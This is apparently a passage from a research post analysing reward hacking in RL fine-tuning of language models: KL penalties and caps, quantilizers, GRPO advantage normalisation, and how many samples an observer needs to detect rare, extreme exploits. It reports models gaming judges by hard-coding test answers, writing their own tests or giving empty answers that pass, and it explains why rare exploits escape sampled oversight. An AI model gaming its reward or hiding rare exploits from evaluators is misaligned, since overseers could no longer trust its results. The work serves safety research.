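In the Pareto example, the top 1% of trajectories score above 10 and average 20. A quantilizer that samples evenly from them therefore earns almost as much as the rare-extreme policies, which average 22, but it scores above 200,000 only once in 400 million trajectories. Its KL divergence is 4.6 nats, thousands of times that of the policy with a threshold of 100,000, but its chi-squared divergence is 99, almost the same as that of the rare-extreme policies. A chi-squared cap of 100 thus permits both the quantilizer and a policy that nearly always copies the base policy but very occasionally takes an extreme trajectory.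 A cap on the ratio permits only the quantilizer, which would be easy to notice because nearly all of its behaviour differs from the base policy's.

Developers can get a similar limit without training by drawing n responses from the base policy and returning the one with the highest score. If scores never tie, no response becomes more than n times as likely as under the base policy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* shows that the Rényi divergence of this best-of-n policy is at most log n at every order, so its average reward grows only slowly with n when the reward is sub-Weibull. With the Pareto reward, the best of 100 responses has an average reward of 17.7, but each answer takes a hundred times as much computation to generate. Capping the probability ratio for each token would take less computation but would be a much weaker limit, because an increase of 1% per token compounds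 to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens.

The cap limits risk only relative to the base policy. If the base policy does something disastrous once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with k = 100 may do it one time in ten. If the base policy is a cautious imitator that never gives an action more probability than a trusted person would, the quantilizer's risk is at most 100 times that person's.

A limit on harm doesn't make the proxy reward more accurate either. In the earlier example with normal utility and an independent Pareto error, the top 1% of responses by proxy reward have an average utility of only 0.2, although their average proxy reward is far higher. Without the error, the top 1% would have an average utility of 2.7. This is a mild case of the failure that Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 for selection at ever higher proxy rewards.

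The loss of useful improvement is also greatest here. On the task that the base policy passes once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with k = 100 can pass at most once in 10,000. It can make the base policy's successes more common, but it cannot reliably do something the base policy almost never does.

### Why total variation distance is worse

One might instead limit the total variation distance, which measures how much probability the trained policy moves. For the rare-extreme policies, this distance is about p, so it shrinks even faster than KL as the threshold rises.

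Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises predicted reward under such a limit raises the probability only of reward-optimal actions, even if the base policy imitates trusted people perfectly. This happens because moving 1% of the probability uses the same amount of the limit wherever it goes. The policy therefore does best by moving probability from the lowest-scoring behaviour to the highest-scoring, even if the trusted people would never choose that behaviour. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the base policy gives zero probability.

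If the reward is bounded, a tight limit on total variation leaves a policy little to gain from rare high-reward trajectories, but it also blocks ordinary improvements. Correcting a mistake that appears in 30% of responses requires a total variation distance of about 0.3, and a limit that loose would also let the policy take the most over-rewarded trajectory 30% of the time.

### Comparing the situations a policy reaches

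In longer tasks, small changes to each action can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated insulin controller. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy action by action, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares policies by their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, giving less weight to later steps.

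Their Theorem 5.1 concerns a proxy reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. If we measure each reward's gain over the base policy in units of its own standard deviation under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √[(1 − r²) · χ²]) / r,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. One can see why by splitting the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the trained policy can raise the remainder by at most √[(1 − r²) · χ²]. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a guarantee of this kind in general.

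The theorem gives the right answer for the opening example, but only if the developer knows the right inputs. Suppose the proxy equals true utility, with a standard deviation of 1, except on the one-in-a-billion trajectory, where an error adds 200,000 points to the proxy. That trajectory raises the proxy's standard deviation to 6.4 and lowers the correlation to 0.16. For a policy that takes it once in 10,000 times, the theorem's lower bound on the true gain is zero, which matches the actual gain. A developer who estimated the inputs from a few thousand samples would almost certainly miss the trajectory, find a correlation of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and conclude that true utility had risen by 20. Laidlaw and colleagues say that developers can test empirically whether the bound is above zero, but this test is unreliable when the variance comes from events too rare to sample.

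They tried the method in five settings where optimising the proxy does damage. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. An unregularised policy has its cars block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while other cars wait to join it. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political downsides of restrictions, and the glucose proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. In the gridworld, a robot earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, because every tomato plant looks watered from there. The language-model setting uses a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

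The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands. Higher is better.

| Regularisation | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
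| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Most of the improvement in the glucose and pandemic settings came from comparing occupancy. Switching from KL to chi-squared made less difference there, and the best pandemic result used KL. In the gridworld, chi-squared mattered more. The language-model column has no occupancy results because the two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a model that writes a single response.

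The figures are somewhat optimistic because each uses the best penalty coefficient for its method. A developer who could not measure true reward would have to guess that coefficient. In the pandemic setting, every penalty achieved less than half of the possible improvement. The best penalised policy scored −10.24, compared with −2.65 for a policy trained on the true reward.

These are all cases of frequent, visible reward hacking, so they do not test rare extremes. Occupancy regularisation with KL would not fix the problem of rare extremes because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, the weakness is in KL divergence itself. An occupancy measure is a probability distribution over states, and their Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed reward distribution. As with the lottery, whether a policy can produce the distribution the theorem describes depends on the environment.

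Chi-squared occupancy regularisation would penalise a rise in rare extreme visits, but developers usually have to estimate the divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and use its output as the log-ratio. If the base policy's samples never include the extreme state, the network cannot learn from them whether the ratio is a thousand or a billion.

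### Bounding the reward

A simpler remedy, which Kwa and colleagues also discuss, is to cap the reward. If we clip the Pareto reward at 1,000, the base policy's average falls only from 2 to 1.999, but a policy that changes one trajectory in 10,000 can raise that average by at most 0.1.

Clipping the reward helps mainly by making exploitation frequent. At β = 0.05, the exact optimum for the clipped reward scores at the ceiling almost every time. A developer would notice this immediately but would still have to correct the reward. Compressing the scores with a logarithm also has limited use, because the logarithm of this Pareto reward has an exponential tail. The optimum then exists only when β is above ½, ten times the value in Open Instruct's code.

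Clipping does the most harm where extreme outcomes are real. Kwa and colleagues' stock-trading agent would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses if developers clipped its profits. Suppose one strategy earns 1 a day, and another earns 2 a day but loses 100,000 once in 10,000 days. The second loses 8 a day on average, but it appears to earn almost 2 a day when profits and losses are clipped at 10. Training would therefore prefer the second strategy, and clipping would have introduced the risk of a rare catastrophic loss.

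Clipping only the gains avoids this, because the theorems concern the upper tail of the proxy reward. The agent would then undervalue strategies that usually lose a little and occasionally gain a lot. That may be acceptable when very high scores are mostly errors. In Atari games, researchers have long clipped changes in score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues cite this as a case where altering the reward need not do harm, because the score is not the real goal.

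### Avoiding sharp maxima

A more recent proposal drops the comparison with a base policy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking often corresponds to a sharp maximum, where a small change to the model would greatly lower its reward. They subtract a multiple of the squared length of the reward gradient from the training objective. To estimate the effect of this term, they compute the gradient, shift the model's parameters slightly along it, and compute it again. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, the extra computation lengthened the average policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

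Gradient regularisation did better than a KL penalty in most of the tests. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of comparisons with reference answers when trained without any penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. On school mathematics problems, where a weak language model judged the answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. Accuracy was 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

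A model with one parameter shows how this penalty would treat a rare, extreme trajectory. The parameter is the log-odds of taking a trajectory that scores U. If the policy takes it with probability p, the gradient of the average reward is p(1 − p)U. When U is 200,000 and p is 1/10,000, the gradient is about 20, and it stays at about 20 if the trajectory becomes ten times rarer and ten times more rewarding. The penalty improves on KL here because the policy can't avoid it by exploiting rarer trajectories with proportionally higher rewards. But the gradient rises to 50,000 when p is one half and returns to zero when the policy always takes the trajectory, so the penalty discourages the move towards constant exploitation but doesn't penalise constant exploitation itself.

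Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge a general form of this weakness. They say their method may favour maxima that are flat but wrong, though they did not observe this. Their theory also assumes that the policy's actions are normally distributed and that the true reward changes smoothly between similar actions. Neither assumption fits language models well. In mathematics, for instance, changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a correct solution may be as sharp a maximum as an exploit. A strong enough gradient penalty would then discourage both.

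## Whether training would produce such a policy

Kwa and colleagues prove that policies with rare, extreme behaviour exist and score well, but they don't prove that training finds them. To produce such a policy, training would have to sample an extreme trajectory and then keep it rare. How rare it stays depends largely on whether developers apply the KL term as a penalty or as a cap.

### One extreme trajectory under a penalty and under a cap

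Suppose the base policy produces a particular trajectory once in 10 billion samples, this trajectory earns a reward R, and every other trajectory earns 0. Under a fixed penalty, the optimal policy is again the exponential tilt, which multiplies the odds of this trajectory by exp(R/β).

| R/β | R at β = 0.05 | How often the optimal policy takes the trajectory | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.03% | 0.0002 |
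| 20 | 1.00 | 4.6% | 0.05 |
| 23 | 1.15 | 49% | 0.57 |
| 26 | 1.30 | 95% | 1.24 |

As the reward rises from 0.75 to 1.3, the optimal policy goes from almost never taking the trajectory to almost always taking it. When the policy rarely takes the trajectory, its reward is unremarkable and adds almost nothing to the average. A score of 200,000 is far above this range, so the optimal policy would take that trajectory almost every time.

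The policy in the opening example, which takes a 200,000-point trajectory once in 10,000 times, is therefore unstable under a fixed penalty. At β = 0.05, taking the trajectory one percentage point more often would add 2,000 to the average reward and less than 0.01 to the penalty. The trajectory will tend to become more common as long as training keeps sampling it.

Under a KL cap, the size of the reward doesn't affect how often the best policy takes the trajectory. Each extra use raises the average reward, so the policy takes it as often as the cap allows. With a base rate of one in 10 billion, it does so about 0.07% of the time under a cap of 0.01 nats, 38% under 8 nats (Ziegler and colleagues' target in one set of runs) and 46% under 10 nats. A tight cap therefore keeps exploitation rare even when the reward is enormous, but a looser cap does so only if the base policy is far less likely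 to take the trajectory. For example, the best sequence that Kwa and colleagues found for the Starling reward model has a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama, so a cap of 8 nats would limit it to about 0.6% of outputs.

Adjusting β to meet a KL target eventually has the same effect, but the transition could be conspicuous. To hold the KL divergence at 0.01 nats when the trajectory scores 200,000, β would have to be about 12,700. Ziegler and colleagues' controller raises β by at most 2% per update, so it would need about 630 updates to reach that value from 0.05. During those updates, the policy could take the trajectory nearly every time.

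When the reward is heavy-tailed, an objective with a fixed KL penalty has no optimum. Kwa and colleagues think training would then be more likely to make both average reward and KL divergence grow without limit than to shrink the divergence to zero. A growing divergence would allow true utility to rise too, but would not guarantee it.

This all-or-nothing behaviour is why Cohen and colleagues had trouble tuning a fixed penalty in their teacher experiment. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became "swamped and ignored". When they made the penalty large enough to prevent this, the policy never learned much.

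*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a less abrupt version of this in a mathematical model of training on noisy pass/fail rewards. Without a KL term, the share of bad responses goes to 0% or 100%, depending on which kind of response the noisy reward favours. With any positive β, the share has a single stable value in between, but if the reward favours bad responses, that value moves towards 100% as β shrinks.

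Real networks also cannot represent every distribution. A hidden policy must copy the base policy almost perfectly while reserving a small probability for one unusual course of action. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when a network cannot represent the exact optimum and β is small, training favours whichever policy passes most often, however far it is from the base policy. The outputs then collapse onto a few passing responses. A developer would notice this loss of variety much more easily than one strange response in 10,000.

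### Frequency, severity and quality

The objective in the earlier result, which subtracts the KL divergence from a bounded function of the average reward, does favour low divergence. (Kwa and colleagues print a plus sign before the divergence, which would reward the policy for departing from the base policy, but their argument requires a minus sign.) If the bounded function is the logistic curve, its value for all three policies in the earlier Pareto table is within a billionth of its maximum of 1, so the objective favours the policy with the lowest divergence, which has the rarest exploits.

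This is the clearest case in which training would favour hidden behaviour, but the objective is unusual. Standard RLHF maximises the average reward itself.

For a KL cap, Kwa and colleagues rely on the earlier toy model, in which the average reward is roughly the quality of ordinary responses plus the frequency of exploits times their severity. Suppose that utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the cap is 8 nats, and the base policy produces a million-point exploit once in a trillion responses. If the system uses all 8 nats to improve its ordinary responses, their average utility rises to 4. If it uses one of those nats for exploits, that average falls only to about 3.8, but the system can now exploit 4% of the time, which adds more than 40,000 to the average reward. Shifting more nats to exploits keeps raising the average reward until almost none are left for quality,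 at which point the system exploits about 31% of the time.

The model thus explains why utility would fall to near the base level, but not why exploits would be rare. The frequency that the cap allows falls only slowly as exploits become more severe. Even an exploit that scored 10¹⁰⁰ and occurred once in 10²⁰⁰ base responses could make up 1.8% of outputs. To keep the million-point exploit below one response in 1,000, the cap would have to be about 0.02 nats. Under caps of several nats, the policy would be more likely to fail often enough for testers to notice.

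### Whether training would find the trajectory

All of this assumes that training has found the extreme trajectory. Reinforcement learning on a language model usually uses responses the model itself has produced, so a trajectory that never occurs in training earns no reward. A million responses sampled from the base policy have a 63% chance of including a trajectory with a probability of one in a million, but only a 0.01% chance of including one with a probability of one in 10 billion.

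These are the base rates in the first two rows of the Pareto table. Training could well find the scores above 1,000 that the first policy relies on, but it would almost certainly miss the scores above 100,000 that the second needs. For the lighter tail e^(−√t), the earlier example used scores that occur once in 10⁴³⁴ trajectories, which no feasible amount of sampling would produce.

Smaller rewards along the way could lead training to an extreme trajectory it would never find by chance. Suppose the trajectory needs two strange steps, each with a probability of one in 100,000, and the first step alone earns a little extra reward. A million responses would include the first step about ten times. If training then made that step common, the second would appear about once in 100,000 responses, and another million would almost certainly include it. By then, however, the first step would be common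 enough for an evaluator to notice.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how often a model must use a loophole by chance before it learns to exploit it in training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without a KL term, using another language model to judge the answers. Some judges accept a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. Before training, the model gave such empty answers in 19 of 174,760 responses, or about once in 9,200. In runs that started at this rate, the model did not learn to exploit the loophole within 300 steps.

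Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to produce such answers more often. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 21 main runs that began with this fine-tuning on hard problems. In all 12, the first exploited pattern was the one with the highest exposure, which is how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. In the main runs, no pattern took hold if it would initially have earned fewer than about 1.9 rewarded responses out of the 256 in each step. Once a pattern took hold, it usually crowded out the others.

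Exploitation can therefore stay rare because training has not sampled it often enough. In the main runs, each exploited pattern had collected at least 234 rewarded responses before exploitation began. At the natural rate, collecting that many would take about 8,400 steps, even if the judge accepted every one. But longer training could end this kind of rarity. It also involved no extreme rewards, since the judge only accepted or rejected each answer.

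In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how initially rare behaviour grew during 325 training runs on programming problems, with more than 19.3 million responses. The model could write its own test function and pass it in one setting, and hard-code the answers to the visible examples in the other. Clear hard-coding was much rarer at first than ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the visible examples, yet it came to dominate training. However, even 19.3 million responses would have had only a 0.2% chance of including a one-in-10-billion trajectory.

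Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploit the loophole. The initial rate of exploitation did not determine when onset occurred. Sampling more responses per prompt could make onset earlier, probably because the exploit had more chances to appear. Onset also came earlier when easy problems came first, perhaps because there were few correct solutions to compete with the exploit once training reached the hard problems. Deng and colleagues used a simulator fitted to other runs to choose problem orderings that delayed onset by 96.6% on average.

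Both studies found that training amplifies an exploit once it appears often enough, but neither tested heavy-tailed rewards. Deng and colleagues gave a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled plus 3 for passing, so an exploit could noticeably raise the average reward only by becoming common.

### Normalised rewards

Both studies used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

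Suppose that one response in a group of G scores R and the others score 0. The mean is R/G and the standard deviation is R · √(G − 1)/G, so the advantage of the outlier is

(R − R/G) / [R · √(G − 1)/G] = √(G − 1).

R cancels, so in a group of 16 the outlier has an advantage of 3.9 whether it scores 1 or 200,000. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no response in a group of G can have an advantage above √(G − 1), whatever the other rewards are. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G. For a group of eight, this lowers the limit from 2.65 to 2.47, the figure in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026). With two responses per group, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays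 a Tournament* (2026) points out.

Limiting how much each extreme trajectory counts removes the incentive for rare, extreme exploits. The policies in the Pareto table take extreme trajectories with probabilities of 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, and all three gain 20 in average reward. If each extreme trajectory counts for at most 3.9, the gains are at most 0.039, 0.00039 and 0.0000039, so making exploits rarer and more extreme reduces a policy's gain.

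Normalisation also makes a fixed KL penalty more effective, because GRPO does not normalise the penalty. At β = 0.05, an advantage of 3.9 outweighs the penalty until training has raised a response's log-probability by roughly 77 nats. An exploit that the base policy produces once in 10 billion times needs an increase of only 23 nats to become certain, so training could still make it common. The Starling sequence would need 1,339.7 nats, so training would stop raising its probability while that probability was still vanishingly small, however high the sequence scored.

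An outlier still affects the other responses in its group. In a group of 16, the remaining 15 each get an advantage of about −0.26 whether they are good or bad, so the group provides almost no information about the quality of ordinary responses. If one response in 10,000 is an exploit, only about one group in 625 contains one.

How rare success is within a group matters more than the size of the reward. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. Most honest attempts at these fail, so an accepted exploit got about 2.6 times the advantage that it got on easy ones.

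These limits depend on how developers implement the algorithm. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agent training in which the software pools every step of every trajectory in a group, giving up to about 200 values. With four trajectories, comparing whole trajectories would limit the advantage to 1.5, but pooling the steps raises the limit to about 14, and measured advantages reached 5 to 9. *TRiMS* (2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, because a lone success in a group otherwise has too much influence. In a batch of 256 responses in groups of eight, one enormous outlier would then get an advantage of about 14, and the advantages in every other group would shrink almost to zero.

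Other developers do not divide by the standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explains that division gives a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 much the same advantages as one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, which discards information about quality. In its tests, models improved faster and reached higher peak rewards without the division. Ackermann and colleagues also use a variant of GRPO that omits it. With an unbounded reward, a 200,000-point outlier in a group of 16 would then have an advantage of 187,500, so severity would again have its full effect.

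### Clipping and current use of the KL term

GRPO also clips its updates. For each token, it takes the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that sampled the response, and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a set range. Lyu and colleagues used a range of 0.8 to 1.28. Clipping limits how fast an exploit can spread, but not how common it can become, because each new batch comes from the latest policy. If a single token determines whether the policy exploits, raising its probability from one in 10,000 to one half takes about 35 updates of 28% each. Progress is slowest at the start because a run with 256 responses per step would sample the exploit only about once in 39 steps.

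A KL term towards the base policy would limit how far the trained policy eventually moves from it, but the trend noted earlier is to leave the term out. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, has no KL term in the objective given in *BFS-PO* (2026), and neither does the clipped objective in *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a framework for agents on mobile phones. Other papers and reports give reasons for omitting it. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to 0 because the term would discourage behaviour that the base model rarely produces, such as stopping its reasoning early. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) considers the term critical with a learned reward model but possibly unnecessary when answers are verifiable. The report on *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, says that the trained model and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of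 two GPUs.

Some developers keep the KL term. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes another phone agent, trained with a penalty on KL divergence from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is meant to limit drift and preserve safety boundaries the model had already learned. In experiments for *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task, so the GRPO baseline used a KL term with β = 0.04. But that term measures divergence from the policy that sampled the latest batch, so it limits how fast the policy changes but does not keep it close to a fixed base policy.

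Ackermann and colleagues also test reference resets, which replace the reference policy in the penalty during training. Resetting to the current policy may make a rare exploit common. At R/β = 15, the optimal policy takes the one-in-10-billion trajectory 0.03% of the time. If that policy becomes the reference, the new optimal policy takes the trajectory 99.9% of the time.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the KL term risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model or a language-model judge. Lyu and colleagues' runs fit this warning, but they did not repeat the runs with a KL term to see whether it would have helped. Without a KL term, a policy scores no better by keeping a high-reward exploit rare, so the exploit would stay rare only if it were hard to find and reinforce.

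### How often trained models exploit their rewards

Published measurements of finished models range from no observed exploitation to exploitation in most attempts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on tool-use tasks, reports exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Several models have low but non-zero rates, including 0.6% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.9% for GPT-4o.

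The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its sibling DeepSeek-V3, which had an exploit rate of 0.6% on the same kind of test. It treats the gap as suggestive evidence that reinforcement learning increased exploitation in this model family. It also warns against pooling rates from different tests, because the rates depend on the tasks, what the model can inspect and what counts as an exploit.

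*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports that caution. Its benchmark plants four types of loophole in 21 text games, and how often a model exploited them in one setting did not predict how often it did so in another. Some loopholes were also much easier to find than others of the same type. At the high end, *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent trajectories (69%). Agents often did legitimate work first, so checking the starting conditions or the final answer would not have caught the exploit.

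None of these measurements shows a model that exploits its reward very rarely but earns an extreme score when it does. The rates just below 1% come closest in frequency, but we don't know how large a reward each exploit would have earned in training or how far the model had moved from its base policy. The rates of 0% do not rule out such behaviour, because a model that exploited its reward once in 10,000 attempts would have about a 90% chance of showing no exploits in a test of 1,000 attempts.

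## How many observed actions it takes to tell the policies apart

Suppose an observer sees only a model's outputs, in the form of n independent trajectories, and must decide whether the base policy or the trained policy produced them. Statisticians treat this as a test between two hypotheses. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, sets out the standard results, which assume that the observer knows exactly how probable each trajectory is under each policy. Real observers know much less, so they need at least as many trajectories.

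### False alarms and misses

The observer can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is concluding that the trained policy produced the sample when the base policy did, and a miss is the reverse. Always giving the same answer makes the two error probabilities add up to 1, so a test is informative only if they add up to less than 1.

Let a be the probability of a false alarm and b the probability of a miss. The observer names the trained policy with probability a if the base policy produced the sample, and with probability 1 − b if the trained policy did. These two probabilities cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of n-trajectory samples, so

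a + b ≥ 1 − TV(πⁿ, π₀ⁿ).

An observer attains this minimum by naming whichever policy makes the sample more probable.

In the two-outcome case, only the number of extreme trajectories in the sample matters, because the trained policy leaves the others in their original proportions. If the observer decides that the sample came from the trained policy whenever it contains at least one extreme trajectory, the probability of a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ and the probability of a false alarm is about nq. For the middle policy in the earlier Pareto table, p is one in 10,000 and q is one in 10 billion, so 30,000 samples give a false-alarm probability of about 0.000003. The smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities is therefore about (1 − p)ⁿ.

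The next table gives the sample sizes for the three policies in the Pareto table, all of which have the same average reward.

| Frequency of extreme trajectories (p) | Samples for a 50% chance of seeing one | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance | Chance of seeing one in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 69 | 299 | 459 | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁴ | about 6,900 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 | 9.5% |
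| 10⁻⁶ | about 690,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 0.1% |

A person could read 299 responses in a few days, but 3 million would need automated screening. If each response has 1,000 tokens, 30,000 responses contain 30 million individual actions.

The number of samples needed also depends on the observer's prior beliefs. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, consider a source that never produces some event and another that produces it with probability ε. The observer gives one of them a small prior probability α and wants an overall error probability of α/10. The observer needs on the order of 1/ε samples if the unlikely source is the one that produces the event, and on the order of log(1/α)/ε if it is the one that never does.

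With ε at one in 10,000 and α at one in 1,000, these come to about 23,000 and 92,000 samples. An observer who starts out nearly certain that a model exploits its reward therefore needs about four times as many samples as one who starts out nearly certain that it doesn't.

### What a clean sample shows

Surgeons face the same problem when a disastrous complication has not yet occurred in their patients. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley had described in 1983. If none of n patients had the complication, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. This bound is the probability r at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no complications in n patients, so (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, r is about 3/n when n is above 30.

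Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate could have been as high as 0.4% or 12%. They therefore considered it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on a single series.

If 1,000 outputs from a language model contain no extreme trajectories, we can rule out rates of such trajectories above about one in 333, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 outputs with no extreme trajectories.

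The upper limit is not an estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be conservative can backfire in further calculations. Suppose one model has produced 1,000 clean outputs and another 100,000. A developer who treated 3/n as the rate would conclude that the first model was a hundred times as dangerous, although the only known difference is how much each was tested.

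The paper recommends including prior knowledge in the estimate instead. For a trained policy, this could include the kind of reward it was trained on. The same clean sample would justify more confidence in a model trained on pass/fail checks than in one trained on an open-ended measure such as profit, because rare exploits gain almost nothing on pass/fail checks.

### A small divergence limits the evidence

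A small KL divergence also limits how well anyone can tell the policies apart. The divergence averages a log-ratio that measures how strongly each trajectory favours one policy over the other. Cohen and colleagues use a version that takes the worst case over what the policy might observe. In their interpretation, when the trained policy chose the actions, this divergence is "the expected amount of evidence we would get confirming that fact".

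Evidence from independent trajectories is additive. The middle policy in the Pareto table has a divergence of 0.0013 nats, so about 2,300 trajectories give an average of 3 nats, equivalent to odds of 20 to 1. This average is misleading because a sample of that size has a 79% chance of containing no extreme trajectory, in which case the evidence slightly favours the base policy. The other 21% of samples contain at least one extreme trajectory, each of which contributes 13.8 nats.

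Two general inequalities turn the divergence into a limit on the total variation distance. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) gives both for n independent samples. Pinsker's inequality is

TV(πⁿ, π₀ⁿ) ≤ √(n · KL/2),

and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is

TV(πⁿ, π₀ⁿ) ≤ √(1 − exp(−n · KL)),

where KL is the divergence for one trajectory. As Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, points out, Pinsker's inequality gives no information once the total divergence exceeds 2 nats, because a total variation distance can never exceed 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber limit always stays below 1 and is never more than √2 times Pinsker's. According to *On $f$-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's is the tighter of the two up to about 1.594 nats. The middle policy reaches that total after about 1,240 trajectories.

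| Number of trajectories | Actual total variation distance | Pinsker limit | Bretagnolle–Huber limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | none | over 0.9999 |

Both limits are correct but very loose for this policy. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality implies that bringing the sum of the two errors down to 5% takes at least 1,800 trajectories, but it actually takes about 30,000.

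The limits are loose because they must hold for every pair of distributions with the same divergence, including pairs that are much easier to tell apart. Canonne's main example compares a fair coin with a slightly biased one. A coin that lands heads 52.5% of the time has about the same divergence from a fair coin as the middle policy has from the base policy. Each toss provides a little evidence, and about 6,000 tosses bring the sum of the errors down to 5%. With the policies, nearly all the evidence comes from events that most trajectories don't contain, so the observer needs five times as many trajectories as tosses.

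### The direction that governs misses

Total variation distance is symmetric, so both inequalities also hold with the reversed divergence, KL(π₀‖π), which is only about p, or 0.0001 nats per trajectory for the middle policy. With this divergence, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a lower bound of 23,000 trajectories, which is much closer to the true figure of 30,000.

Stein's lemma explains why the reversed divergence is more informative here. Suppose the observer accepts some fixed probability of a false alarm and chooses the test with the fewest misses. The lemma, in the form given in *Applications of Information Theory* (2016), implies that the probability of a miss eventually falls roughly as

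exp(−n · KL(π₀‖π)).

If the observer fixes the probability of a false alarm, the probability of a miss falls roughly as exp(−n · KL(π₀‖π)). KL(π₀‖π) is about p, so this agrees with the earlier result of (1 − p)ⁿ. If the observer instead fixes the probability of a miss, the probability of a false alarm falls roughly as exp(−n · KL(π‖π₀)).

The KL penalty in training therefore uses the divergence that governs false alarms. If the base policy takes the extreme trajectory less often, KL(π‖π₀) and the penalty rise, but an observer is no more likely to see the trained policy take it. If the base policy never takes it, KL(π‖π₀) is infinite. The observer can then avoid false alarms entirely by naming the trained policy only after seeing the trajectory, but still misses the trained policy with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) extends Stein's lemma to this infinite case.

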